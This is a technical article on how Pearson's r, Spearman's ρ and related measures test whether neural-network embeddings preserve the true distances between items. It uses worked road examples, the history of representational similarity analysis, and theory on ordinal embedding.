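# Pearson and Spearman Correlation as Tests of Distance Structure in Learned Embeddings

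## What is compared when latent distances are correlated with true distances?

A trained neural network represents each item it processes, such as a word, a photograph or a position in a game, as a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. This vector is the item's embedding. A researcher can read embeddings from a table in the model with one row per word, or record them from a hidden layer (a stage of computation between input and output) while the model processes the item. An embedding often has hundreds or thousands of entries, and a single entry rarely has an obvious meaning.

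The items that embeddings represent often have a layout of their own, given by the kilometres between cities, the measured differences between colours, or the coordinates of states in a simulator. A common way to test whether training has given the embeddings the same layout is to correlate latent distances, which are distances between embeddings, with true distances, which are distances between the same items in the world or the simulator. If the layouts match, the vector for Paris is nearer to the one for Brussels than to the one for Tokyo, and by roughly the right factor. Researchers report the Pearson correlation (r), the Spearman correlation (ρ) or both. They usually take a high ρ to mean that the embeddings keep the order of the distances, and a high r to mean that they keep the distances themselves.

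### From vectors to two lists of numbers

Unless a study specifies something else, the latent distance is Euclidean. Subtract one vector from the other entry by entry, square the differences, add them up and take the square root:

$$d(z_i, z_j) = \sqrt{\sum_k (z_{ik} - z_{jk})^2}$$

Doing this for every pair of n items fills an n-by-n table called the distance matrix. Neuroscientists call it a representational dissimilarity matrix. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain that it has the same items in the same order along both sides, and zeros on the diagonal, where each item is compared with itself. They add that one can compute such a matrix from a brain region, people's judgements or a hidden layer of a neural network.

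The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, so half of the table is redundant. Researchers usually keep only the entries above the diagonal, which leaves n(n−1)/2 distances, or 6 for four items and 4,950 for a hundred. Including the diagonal would add n pairs of matching zeros to the two lists, which would normally raise the correlation whether or not the model had learned anything. Counting each pair of items twice would not change either coefficient, but it would make the sample look twice as large as it is.

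The true distances go into a second list in the same order, so numbers at the same position in the two lists belong to the same pair of items.

Suppose four places lie on a straight road, with A at kilometre 0, B at 1, C at 3 and D at 7. A small model represents them with two-dimensional embeddings: A as (2, 1), B as (5, 5), C as (11, 13) and D as (23, 29). The vectors for A and B differ by 3 in the first entry and 4 in the second, so their latent distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. The same calculation gives the latent distances for the other five pairs.

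| Pair | True distance | Latent distance | Rank in both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| B–C | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| A–C | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| C–D | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| B–D | 6 | 30 | 5 |
| A–D | 7 | 35 | 6 |

### The two coefficients

Write $x_k$ for the true distance of pair k, $y_k$ for its latent distance, and a bar for the mean of a list. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k (x_k - \bar{x})(y_k - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_k (x_k - \bar{x})^2 \; \sum_k (y_k - \bar{y})^2}}$$

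The numerator is large and positive when pairs that are farther apart than average in the world are also farther apart than average in the model. The denominator scales the result to lie between −1 and 1. In the example, the true distances have a mean of 3.83 and the latent distances a mean of 19.17. The numerator is 134.17. The squared deviations add up to 26.83 for the true distances and 670.83 for the latent distances, so the denominator is the square root of 26.83 × 670.83, which is also 134.17, and r = 1.

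The Spearman correlation puts ranks through the same formula. The smallest distance in each list becomes 1, the next smallest 2, and so on, with equal distances sharing the average of the ranks they occupy. If neither list contains ties, the formula shortens to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k g_k^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where m is the number of pairs of items and $g_k$ is the gap between the two ranks of pair k. Here every gap is zero, and ρ = 1 as well.

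If A and B trade vectors, the six latent distances stay the same, but four of them now belong to different pairs: A–C has 10, B–C has 15, A–D has 30 and B–D has 35. The numerator of r falls to 124.17, which lowers r from 1 to 0.93. Four pairs now have a rank gap of 1, so ρ falls from 1 to 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. Both correlations are still high, even though the model has swapped two of the four places. If C and D trade vectors instead, r drops to −0.19 and ρ to −0.03, because C and D are far enough apart that swapping them turns short distances into long ones.

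Both coefficients summarise a Shepard diagram, which is worth drawing as well. This is a scatter plot of latent distance against true distance, with one point per pair of items. For the original embedding, the six points lie on a straight line through zero with a slope of 5. Exchanging A and B moves four of them off the line. The diagram is named after the psychologist Roger Shepard, who often used similar plots. Shepard (1987) includes twelve such plots, for stimuli ranging from coloured squares to speech sounds. Each shows how much people or pigeons generalised from one stimulus to another against the distance between the two in a reconstructed psychological space.

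### Why distances and not coordinates

The correlation uses distances rather than positions because an embedding with a thousand entries has no entry marked "latitude", and there is no reason why training should have lined up any single entry with north. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values can produce the same arrangement, but rotated or mirrored. The same problem arose in *Geometric organization of olfactory descriptor data in the Poincaré disk* (Medbouhi, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), which arranged smell ratings on a disk and therefore interpreted only where the points lay relative to each other.

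Distances get round the problem. Suppose every embedding z changes to Qz + b, where Q is a rotation or reflection and b is a fixed shift. Subtracting two changed embeddings cancels b, and Q does not alter the length of what remains:

$$\lVert (Qz_i + b) - (Qz_j + b) \rVert = \lVert Q(z_i - z_j) \rVert = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert$$

The toy embedding above is the road rotated by about 53 degrees, moved so that A sits at (2, 1), and enlarged five times. Rotating and moving the road don't change the distances in the table. Enlarging it multiplies them all by 5, which doesn't affect the correlation. Researchers usually want this, because latent units have no fixed conversion to kilometres. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, a guide for brain researchers, illustrates the point with Madison, Wisconsin, and the vastly bigger São Paulo. The difference in size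 does not by itself mean that the cities' layouts differ.

The distance matrix also preserves everything about the arrangement except its position and orientation. Warren Torgerson published a method in 1952 for recovering the positions from the distances, and Meulman's *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling* sets out the steps. The method squares the distances, subtracts the row and column means so that every row and column adds up to zero, multiplies by −½, and takes the eigenvectors of the result, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. For the four places, this returns the original positions measured from their average, which are −2.75, −1.75, 0.25 and 4.25, or their mirror image.

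### Where the method comes from

Torgerson's procedure needs numbers that behave like distances, which psychologists seldom had. Someone may be sure that orange looks more like red than green does without knowing by how much. Shepard began working on this problem at Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1960. According to the recollection that Meulman quotes, his program moved points until the order of the distances between them was as nearly as possible the reverse of the order of the similarities, then looked for the smallest number of dimensions in which that still held acceptably well. It first converged on 17 March 1961. *The Analysis of Proximities* (Shepard, 1962) presented the method as a way to recover the coordinates of a set of points from only an unknown monotonic function of their distances, meaning one that always rises or always falls as the distance grows.

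His colleague Joseph Kruskal turned the idea into a problem of statistical fitting. *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis* (Kruskal, 1964) takes as its fundamental hypothesis that dissimilarities and distances are monotonically related, and defines a measure, called stress, of how badly a given arrangement violates it. Stress adds up the squared differences between the distances in the arrangement and the best-fitting rescaled dissimilarities, where any rescaling that preserves their order is allowed. Like Spearman's ρ, it therefore depends on the order of the dissimilarities rather than their exact values. Shepard and Kruskal had only this order and looked for an arrangement to fit it, whereas someone who tests an embedding already has both arrangements and wants to know how well they agree.

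In 1970, Shepard and Susan Chipman gave a reason to count a likeness between two sets of distances as representation. They proposed looking for a resemblance between the relations among objects and the relations among their internal representations, rather than between each object and its own representation. They called this a second-order isomorphism. By this standard, the vector for Paris should relate to the vectors for Lyon and Tokyo roughly as Paris relates to Lyon and Tokyo, but it doesn't have to resemble Paris itself. Their evidence came from the shapes of American states. According to Tversky (1979), people who judged similarity of shape from the states' names alone gave answers much like those they gave when looking at outline drawings.

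Neuroscientists adopted the idea under the name representational similarity analysis. To test a network model against brain activity directly, one has to decide which unit of the model corresponds to which neuron or voxel (a small block of tissue in a brain scan). *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) avoids this form of the unlabelled-axes problem by comparing distance matrices. The approach also allows comparisons across species. One well-known application, reviewed in *Representational maps in the brain*, compared brain scans of people with recordings from single neurons in monkeys as both looked at pictures of animate and inanimate things. The comparison was possible because each brain yields a matrix of distances between the same pictures, even though no neuron in one brain has a counterpart in the other.

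The 2008 paper had forerunners, some of which dealt with artificial networks. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) had already asked how to assess representational similarity in neural systems in *How Can I Know What You Think?*. *Introduction to representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, 2015) lists later work by the same pair among the sources of the method, along with a 1998 study by Shimon Edelman and colleagues. Researchers now routinely compare layers of artificial networks with brain data. In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, for example, researchers used 24 objects, or 276 pairs, to compute one matrix for each kind of brain signal and each network layer they studied, then compared the matrices by Spearman correlation.

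Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlation because brain scanner measurements may be nonlinearly related to the underlying neural activity, so even a correct model can be trusted to predict only the order of the measured dissimilarities. When a model predicts many equal distances, they prefer Kendall's τ<sub>A</sub>, another rank coefficient, to Spearman's ρ. This argument does not apply directly to a neural network, whose activations a researcher can read exactly. Preferring Spearman's ρ for embeddings requires a different reason, such as an expectation that the model itself represents distance on a nonlinear scale.

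### The usual reading, in a recent case

The smell study by Medbouhi and colleagues shows how the test is currently done. One of their datasets contains 480 rating profiles, from three people who each rated 160 odorants on 15 scales such as sweet, burnt and musky. The true distance between two profiles is the Euclidean distance between their lists of 15 ratings. The embedding places each profile as a point on a two-dimensional disk with hyperbolic geometry, in which distances grow rapidly towards the edge, and the latent distance is the hyperbolic distance between two points. The researchers took the upper triangle of each distance matrix without the diagonal, which gave two lists of 114,960 distances, and correlated the lists. Over ten random starts, Pearson's r averaged 0.82 and Spearman's ρ averaged 0.81.

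They describe Pearson as measuring linear agreement between the two sets of distances, and Spearman as measuring how well the embedding preserves their ranking. They use both as checks on quality and report no p-values. That is reasonable in their setting because training minimises the squared differences between input distances and embedding distances, so the correlations mostly show how well it met that objective. A language model trained to predict text has no geographic distances in its objective. If its embeddings of city names also gave a correlation of 0.82, the correlation would have to support a stronger claim, that the embeddings have a spatial arrangement the model was not trained to produce. Linear agreement is also weaker than agreement between the distances themselves, because a linear relationship can have any intercept, while proportional distances require an intercept of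 zero.

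## What does each coefficient detect, and what does it ignore?

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) ranks the usual measures of agreement between two lists of distances from strictest to most lenient. The strictest is squared error, which reaches zero only if every latent distance equals the true distance for the same pair. Brain researchers can rarely use this standard, because the signal-to-noise ratio varies between people and between recording sessions, so a model cannot predict the absolute size of the distances. Cosine similarity allows the two lists to differ by a common scaling factor. A correlation coefficient such as Pearson's r also drops the assumption that a predicted distance of zero should be measured as zero. The rank correlations, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ, further drop the assumption that the relationship is linear.

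With x for a true distance and y for the latent distance of the same pair, the measures line up like this:

| Measure | Perfect score when | What can vary freely |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | y = x | Nothing |
| Cosine similarity | y = ax, with a > 0 | The unit of distance |
| Pearson's r | y = ax + b, with a > 0 | The unit and an added constant |
| Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ | y rises whenever x rises | Everything except the order |

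### Pearson's r does not test for proportional distances

People who say that an embedding preserves distances usually mean that it has metric structure. The latent distances are proportional to the true ones, so a city twice as far away in kilometres is also twice as far away in the model. Ordinal structure is the weaker property that the latent distances come in the right order, whatever their sizes. The measure that matches metric structure is cosine similarity:

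$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{\sum_k x_k y_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k x_k^2 \; \sum_k y_k^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is Pearson's formula without subtracting the means (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020, *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*). It equals 1 only if one list of distances is a positive multiple of the other. Pearson's r also equals 1 in that case. Adding the same constant to every latent distance then changes their ratios but leaves r at 1.

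Schütt and colleagues describe cosine similarity as comparing values on a ratio scale, Pearson's r on an interval scale and rank correlation on an ordinal scale. Celsius temperature is an interval scale. Its zero is arbitrary, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Pearson's r treats the zero of a distance scale as arbitrary too, even though a distance of zero means that two items are in the same place.

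Two lists of distances can correlate perfectly even when their points form different shapes. In an example by Borg and Groenen, which the reference page *congruence coefficient* (djmw, 2004) reproduces, one set of three points has distances 1, 2 and 3, so the points lie on a straight line. Another set has distances 2, 3 and 4, so its points form a triangle. The page attributes the problem to subtracting the mean, which turns distances into numbers that may be negative and so are no longer distances. It recommends the congruence coefficient, which in its unweighted form is the cosine similarity above.

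Cosine similarity has a serious drawback of its own, though. Distances are never negative, so any two lists of them have a fairly high cosine. Borg and Mair (2022), in *A Note on Procrustean Fittings of Noisy Configurations*, scattered 100 points at random over a disk, scattered another 100 independently, and found a cosine of 0.81 between the two sets of distances. With 15,000 points it was 0.82. For two unrelated lists the expected value is roughly

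$$\frac{\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\overline{x^2}}} \cdot \frac{\bar{y}}{\sqrt{\overline{y^2}}}$$

and each of these fractions approaches 1 as the distances in a list become more alike. Suppose an embedding puts four places equally far from one another, so that it holds no information about their layout. Its distances still have a cosine of 0.88 with those between the places at kilometres 0, 1, 3 and 7. Borg and Mair therefore advise comparing the coefficient with values from random arrangements. Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ are easier to read in this respect, because they average zero when one shuffles the distances in one list at random.

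### Four distortions of a known layout

We can test what the coefficients detect by distorting the road with A at kilometre 0, B at 1, C at 3 and D at 7. The table gives the latent distances under three distortions, all of which keep the order of the six distances.

| Pair | True distance | Square root | 10 + true distance | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 1.00 | 11 | 1.12 |
| B–C | 2 | 1.41 | 12 | 1.32 |
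| A–C | 3 | 1.73 | 13 | 1.38 |
| C–D | 4 | 2.00 | 14 | 1.40 |
| B–D | 6 | 2.45 | 16 | 1.41 |
| A–D | 7 | 2.65 | 17 | 1.41 |
| Longest ÷ shortest | 7 | 2.65 | 1.55 | 1.26 |
| ρ | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| r | | 0.99 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Cosine similarity | | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

If each latent distance is the square root of the true one, A–D is only 2.65 times as long as A–B instead of seven times, yet r is 0.99, which most readers would take as near-perfect preservation of distance. The road also changes shape. The squares of the latent distances add up along it (1 + 2 = 3 for A, B and C), so by Pythagoras it now turns a right angle at B and another at C, and it needs three dimensions. Pearson's r stays high because the square root is close to a straight line over this range. Even for distances spread uniformly from zero to any maximum, the correlation between the distances and their square roots is 0.98.

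Adding 10 to every distance leaves both coefficients at exactly 1 but distorts the ratios more. The longest distance was 7 times the shortest and is now only 17/11 times the shortest. In the world, the route from A to C through B is as short as the direct one. In the model, the direct distance is 13 and the route through B is 11 + 12 = 23, and the four places now form an irregular tetrahedron.

Linearly normalising a whole dissimilarity matrix changes neither Pearson's r nor Spearman's ρ. Jeong (2026) notes this limitation in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, which compares how twelve small language models represent 21 emotions by taking the Spearman correlation between their matrices of cosine-based dissimilarities. In the base version of Google's Gemma-3 1B, nearly all vectors point in almost the same direction, and its matrix correlated at only about 0.20 with that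 of every other model. Linear normalisation cannot correct for this difference. Jeong instead recommends reporting the raw correlation next to a measure of how closely each model's vectors align, so that readers can recognise an unreliable comparison.

The saturating column uses the formula

$$y = \sqrt{2(1 - e^{-x})}$$

which is the distance between two vectors of length 1 whose dot product is e<sup>−x</sup>. It climbs quickly at first and then flattens out below √2, or about 1.414. Distances like these can arise when training rewards a model for telling near items from far ones but not far ones from very far ones. The order survives, so ρ is 1, while r drops to 0.79. By rank, the step from 6 to 7 kilometres counts for as much as the step from 1 to 2, although in the latent space the first is 0.001 and the second is 0.19. A perfect ρ can therefore rest on differences so small that slight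 noise would reverse them.

That 0.79 is the highest r these two lists of six numbers can reach, because they are already in the same order, and pairing smallest with smallest and largest with largest maximises the sum of products in Pearson's formula. The lecture slides *Dependence modeling with copulas Part II* (2022) show that the distributions of two variables can restrict which correlations between −1 and 1 are attainable. Their example compares e<sup>Z</sup> with e<sup>σZ</sup>, where Z is normally distributed. The two always rise together, but for σ = 4 their correlation is 0.01. So in an extreme case, r can be almost zero even when the order matches perfectly.

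The remaining distortion needs a different road, with A at 0, B at 1, C at 20 and D at 23. Suppose the model swaps the positions of A and B, and those of C and D. The two short distances, A–B and C–D, remain correct at 1 and 3, but the four long ones, which should be 19, 20, 22 and 23, become 23, 22, 20 and 19, the reverse order. Pearson's r is still 0.96, because 98% of the squared deviations in the true distances come from the difference between the short and long groups, which the model preserves. Spearman's ρ is 0.43, because four of the six ranks are wrong. Kendall's τ is even lower, at 0.2. It takes the number of pairs of distances that the two lists order alike, subtracts the number they order differently, and divides by the total number of pairs, which here gives (9 − 6)/15.

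This case also shows that the ranking of measures from strict to lenient holds only for perfect scores. If r is 1, then ρ is 1, but an r of 0.96 does not guarantee a high ρ.

### Reading r and ρ together

Reporting both coefficients helps because they fail in different ways. The "high" and "low" labels in this table are approximate, since what counts as high or low depends on the items.

| r | ρ | Example | Likely explanation | What remains open |
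|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Square root; 10 + true distance | The points in the Shepard diagram lie near a rising line or a gentle curve | Whether the line passes through zero, so that ratios survive |
| Low | High | Saturating distances | The order is right but the relation is strongly curved | Whether the differences among the long distances are larger than the noise |
| High | Low | Two close pairs, each swapped | The model separates groups of items but muddles the distances between them, or a few very long distances dominate | Whether there is any correct layout inside a group |
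| Low | Low | C and D swapped on the original road | The latent distances do not rise steadily with the true ones | Whether they do so over short distances, or in part of the layout |

It is easy to read too much into the last row. Suppose the original road is bent into a ring 8 kilometres around, so that D is one kilometre from A going the other way round. The six straight-line distances across the ring have an r of −0.08 and a ρ of 0.03 with the distances along the original road. Judging by either coefficient, the model would seem to have learned nothing, but the four places are still in the right order around the ring, and anyone who plotted them would see it.

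When both coefficients are high, a Shepard diagram can settle some of what they leave open. Non-metric multidimensional scaling, Shepard and Kruskal's method, accepts any rising curve in this diagram. The metric form fits a straight line through the origin, according to PRIMER-e's *Further nMDS/mMDS developments*. An embedding with metric structure should meet both criteria. Checking where the cloud of points meets the vertical axis will often show that an embedding fails the second. In the example with 10 added, the line meets that axis at 10, not at the origin.

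### Normality, outliers, range and ties

Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line even when the data aren't normally distributed, though statistics courses often teach normality as a condition for using it. Calkins, in *Some Effects of Non-Normal Distribution Shape*, holds that even using r as a description requires two jointly normal variables, and reports that departures from this can have a sizeable effect on the size of r. That finding is right, and the saturating distances are an example, but it doesn't make r invalid. Significance tests also depend less on normality than many people suppose. Lumley (2009), in *Does pearson correlation assume bivariate normality of the data?*, a post to a mailing list for users of the statistics software R, explains that if two variables are uncorrelated, the coefficient is normally distributed around zero in large samples, whatever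 the variables' own distributions. That result is for independent observations, and distances that share an item are not independent of each other.

For two jointly normal variables, *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes* (de Winter, Gosling and Potter, 2016) gives a formula by which the population coefficients never differ by more than 0.018. By comparison, the gap is 0.21 for the saturating distances and 0.53 for the swapped pairs. With many items, gaps like these strongly suggest that the scatter plot is curved, clumped or stretched by extreme values.

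Another common rule is to use Pearson's r for linear relationships and Spearman's ρ for monotonic ones. The rule is roughly sound for judging the shape of a relationship, since a perfect r shows a linear relationship and a perfect ρ shows a monotonic one. Shape matters more in work on embeddings, where there is seldom much doubt that the two variables are related. *Myths about linear and monotonic associations* disputes the rule as a guide to testing whether two variables are related at all. It gives families of curved monotonic relationships for which Pearson's r is the better choice, and linear ones for which the rank coefficients are.

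In the simulation study *The effect of normality and outliers on bivariate correlation coefficients in psychology*, outliers affected the coefficients more than the shape of the distribution did. Spearman's ρ is less sensitive to outliers because the largest of m values gets rank m, however extreme it is. De Winter and colleagues found that ρ varied less than r from sample to sample in survey data with heavy tails (many extreme values), but more than r when the variables were normal. They recommend r for light tails, and ρ for heavy tails or when outliers are present.

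In a distance matrix, though, one outlying item produces several outlying distances. Suppose we return to the first road with C and D swapped, where r was −0.19 and ρ was −0.03, and add a fifth place, E, at kilometre 100, which the model places correctly. Four of the ten distances now involve E, and Pearson's r jumps to 0.998 and ρ to 0.77, even though C and D are still swapped. Among a hundred items, one remote item would supply only 99 of 4,950 distances, too few to move ρ much, but r could still rise a lot. So a study of European cities that includes Honolulu should report the result without Honolulu.

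The range of distances affects r even without outliers. With the saturating formula, r rises from 0.79 to 0.98 on a road a tenth as long, with places at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, and falls to 0.60 on a road ten times as long as the original. The model converts true distance into latent distance by the same rule in all three cases, and ρ is always 1. So if one study reports a higher r for towns in a single region than another does for cities across the world, the first study's model doesn't necessarily have the better map, because it may only have been tested on distances where the curve is nearly straight.

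Ties occur when true distances are whole numbers, such as the number of moves between two positions in a game. Schütt and colleagues warn that an ordinary Spearman correlation favours distance matrices with many tied ranks, and they prefer a version that averages over random tie-breaks.

### Are ranks the better choice for a neural network?

Nili and colleagues prefer ranks because a brain scanner may distort distances, and *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) repeats the advice ten years later for the same reason. Researchers can read a neural network's activations directly, without a scanner. If the Shepard diagram for a language model's city embeddings bends, the bend comes from the embeddings or from the researcher's choice of distance. Switching to ρ would hide that bend, which is the answer for someone who wants to know whether the model keeps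 distances in proportion.

A better argument for ranks is that the true distances may themselves be on the wrong scale. A model that learns about cities from text might reflect travel time, trade or shared borders, and nobody knows in advance how these translate into kilometres. The same problem arises when distances between colours are measured by wavelength. In such cases a hypothesis may predict only the order of the distances, and it would be unfair to require a linear relationship. Comparisons between two networks are similar, because neither list of distances has a natural unit or a known scale. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses Spearman's ρ for such comparisons, but *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) uses Pearson's r to compare multimodal language models with people.

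Noise gives a reason to tolerate an added constant, and so to prefer Pearson's r to cosine similarity. Diedrichsen and colleagues show that if one estimates two activity patterns by averaging M noisy measurements of each, the squared distance between them comes out too large on average:

$$E(\hat{d}^2) = d^2 + \frac{v}{M}$$

where d is the distance without noise and v is the noise variance of the difference between the two patterns. If v/M is the same for every pair, it adds a constant to the squared distances, which no correlation coefficient registers. (For plain Euclidean distances the match is only approximate, because after the square root the constant lifts short distances more than long ones.) A network's response to one fixed input usually has no noise worth mentioning. But researchers often average a word's embedding over several sentences, and then the choice of sentences plays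 the part of noise.

Neither r nor ρ corrects for unequal noise. If one city's embedding averages five sentences and the others average fifty, the first city will seem too far from all the others. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated data that contained only noise, slightly correlated (0.15) between neighbouring conditions, and compared them with two models by Pearson correlation. Each model should have fit better in half the runs, but the same one did in 76.8% of them. The bias disappeared when they estimated each distance by multiplying differences from separate sets of measurements, so that the noise was no longer squared. For embeddings, this means splitting each word's sentences into two halves, computing the difference vector between two words in each half, and taking the dot product of the two vectors.

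## If the order of all distances is right, are the distances themselves right?

On a flat map with many places, the order of all the distances nearly determines the distances themselves, apart from overall scale. A hundred places have 200 coordinates but 4,950 distances. Those distances can be compared in more than 12 million pairs, and knowing which distance in a pair is longer rules out some arrangements of the places. In 1966 Shepard argued that with enough points, the order of the distances determines the arrangement almost completely, though it can still be shifted, rotated, mirrored or rescaled. This holds only under conditions that small sets of items and high-dimensional embeddings don't meet, so a ρ of 1 doesn't always imply metric structure, and metric structure still needs to be distinguished from ordinal structure.

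The road with A at kilometre 0, B at 1, C at 3 and D at 7 has too few places for the order of the distances to determine the distances themselves. If A, B and C stay where they are, D can lie anywhere beyond kilometre 6 without changing the order of the six distances. With D at kilometre 1,000, ρ between the original and new distances is still 1, and r is 0.87.

Suppose instead that the road is 1,000 kilometres long, with a town at each end and never more than 2 kilometres between neighbouring towns. A model places the towns on a straight line and gets the order of all the distances right. The first town past the halfway point is nearer to the far end than to the start, so it must also lie past halfway in the model. For the same reason, the last town before halfway must lie before halfway in the model. Repeating the argument for each half constrains the towns near the quarter points, and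 so on. Ellenberg and Jain (2019), in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding*, use this halving to bound the error. For this road, once the model's line has the right scale, it places every town within 23 kilometres of its true position.

### The conditions

Kleindessner and Luxburg (2014), in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding*, gave the first formal proof of Shepard's claim for large finite sets of points. Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, simplified the proof, relaxed its conditions and worked out how fast the error shrinks. His version requires the following:

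- The true positions lie in a bounded, connected, open region of d-dimensional Euclidean space. "Open" means that the region has full dimension, so a curve drawn in a plane doesn't qualify.
- As the number of items grows, they fill the region and leave no permanent holes.
- The embeddings lie in a bounded part of a Euclidean space with the same dimension d.
- Whenever one true distance is shorter than another, its latent distance is no longer than the other's.

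Write $x_i$ for the true position of item i and $z_i$ for its embedding. Then there is a similarity S, meaning a combination of shift, rotation, reflection and rescaling, for which

$$\max_i \lVert z_i - S(x_i) \rVert \le C \, w \, h$$

Here w is the width of the area that contains the embeddings, h is the distance from the emptiest spot in the true region to the nearest item, and C depends only on the region and its dimension d. With n items, h cannot shrink faster than $n^{-1/d}$. Halving h takes about four times as many items in a plane and about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions. The formula gives an upper bound on the error, and Ellenberg and Jain leave open whether the error itself shrinks more slowly in higher dimensions.

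The fourth condition is stricter than necessary. Arias-Castro shows that comparing distances from the same item is enough for the embeddings to approach a similarity, at least away from awkward boundaries. Even comparing each item's distances to a set of landmarks is enough, as long as the landmarks also gradually fill the region.

Connectedness matters more in practice. Ellenberg and Jain put half of their points near 0 on a line and the other half near 1, then move the second group 1,000 units away, which doesn't change the order of the distances. Their example is a list of words, half colours and half animals. People can reliably say that red is more like blue than like bird, but we can't tell from such answers whether bird is ten times or ten thousand times as far from red as blue is. A test set of European and Australian cities has the same weakness.

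### Why the proof works

Shepard argued that if a map of the whole plane onto itself keeps equal distances equal, it turns every circle into a circle. Only similarities and maps that include an inversion, which swaps the inside of a circle with its outside, do this. An inversion would change the size order of circles with the same centre, so the map must be a similarity. Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane (2023) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal and External Unfolding* that Shepard took for granted that the map reaches every point of the space exactly once, which doesn't follow immediately from preserving the order.

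The newer proof avoids this assumption. It starts with infinitely many items that fill a region, and goes roughly like this:

1. Items that are close together stay close. Suppose two neighbouring items end up a distance s apart in the model. Every pair that is farther apart in the world must then be at least s apart in the model. A filled region contains enormous numbers of items that are all farther from one another than those two neighbours, and a bounded area of d dimensions has room for only so many points at least s apart. So s must shrink towards zero as the neighbours get closer.
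2. Equal distances stay equal. If B and C are equally far from A, move C slightly outwards. A–B is now the shorter distance, so it can't be the longer one in the model. Let C slide back, and by continuity A–B is still no longer than A–C. The same argument with B and C exchanged gives the reverse, so the two are equal.
3. Midpoints stay midpoints. In a plane, join two equilateral triangles along an edge to make a rhombus. Both triangles stay equilateral, so their outer corners remain mirror images across the shared edge. The point midway between the outer corners stays equally far from both of them, and equally far from the two shared corners, which leaves only one place for it.
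4. Repeated halving then keeps straight lines straight and evenly spaced. The map could still stretch one direction more than another, but that would make some equal distances unequal.

A limiting argument extends the result to large finite sets. The midpoint step requires the model to have the same dimension as the world. If the world is a plane but the model has three dimensions, the rhombus can fold along the edge its two triangles share while both stay equilateral, so the midpoint no longer has to lie halfway between the outer corners.

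### With extra dimensions, the order can be perfect and the proportions wrong

For a road, the theorem no longer holds once a single extra dimension is allowed. If a straight road is bent into a half circle, the straight-line distances between towns still increase with the distances along the road, so ρ is 1 however many towns there are. But the two ends are now 36% too close together, relative to the distances between close neighbours. If the towns are evenly spread, r is about 0.99, so it barely reflects the distortion either.

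With n − 1 dimensions for n items, proportions can disappear almost entirely. Give the shortest true distance rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on, write $R_{ij}$ for the rank of the pair i and j, and look for embeddings with

$$\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 = 1 + \varepsilon R_{ij}$$

where ε is a small positive number. All items are then almost equally far apart, but the tiny differences come in the right order. On the road with four places and ε = 0.01, the latent distances run from 1.005 to 1.030. The longest is 2.4% longer than the shortest, where it should be seven times as long. Still, ρ is 1 and r is 0.99.

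To see that such embeddings exist, give every vector a squared length of ½ and every pair of vectors the inner product $-\varepsilon R_{ij}/2$. Since

$$\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 = \lVert z_i \rVert^2 + \lVert z_j \rVert^2 - 2\, z_i \cdot z_j$$

the squared distances come out as required. The Gram matrix G is the table of all these inner products, with ½ on the diagonal. Vectors with a given Gram matrix exist if $a^\top G a$ is never negative for any list of weights a, because that number is the squared length of the weighted sum of the vectors. Here

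$$a^\top G a \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i a_i^2 \Bigl( 1 - \varepsilon \sum_{j \neq i} R_{ij} \Bigr)$$

If ε times the sum of each item's ranks is below 1, the right-hand side is positive unless all the weights are zero, so G is positive definite. On the road, D has the largest sum, 4 + 5 + 6 = 15, so any ε below 1/15 works. Factoring G gives n vectors, and n points always fit into n − 1 dimensions, just as three points fit into a plane. Bilu and Linial give essentially this proof in *Monotone Maps, Sphericity and Bounded Second Eigenvalue* and describe the result as apparently folklore.

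The construction works for any order of the distances, including a random one. A high Pearson's r doesn't rule this out, because as ε shrinks, r approaches the correlation between the true distances and their own ranks, which is 0.98 if the true distances are normally distributed. The construction resembles the example with an added constant, except that here the constant makes up nearly all of each distance.

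*Calibrated Similarity For Reliable Geometric Analysis Of Embedding Spaces* (Tacheny, 2026) reports that cosine similarities in pretrained embeddings have a strong rank correlation with human judgements, but that the scores fall in a narrow band of high values whether or not the items are related.

### Dimension and number of items

Most orders of distances can't occur in a low-dimensional space. In a plane, no more than five items can all be closer to a central item than to one another. Four items have six distances, which could come in 720 orders if there are no ties. Checking the cases shows that only 120 of these can occur on a line. *On prescribing total preorders and linear orders to pairwise distances of points* (Almendra-Hernández and Martínez-Sandoval, 2021) proves that n − 2 dimensions are enough for any order without ties among the distances between n items, so all 720 can occur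 in a plane. *Exact Limits of Random Projections for Preserving Geometry* (2026) reports that whether n − 3 dimensions are enough has been an open question since a correction in February 2026.

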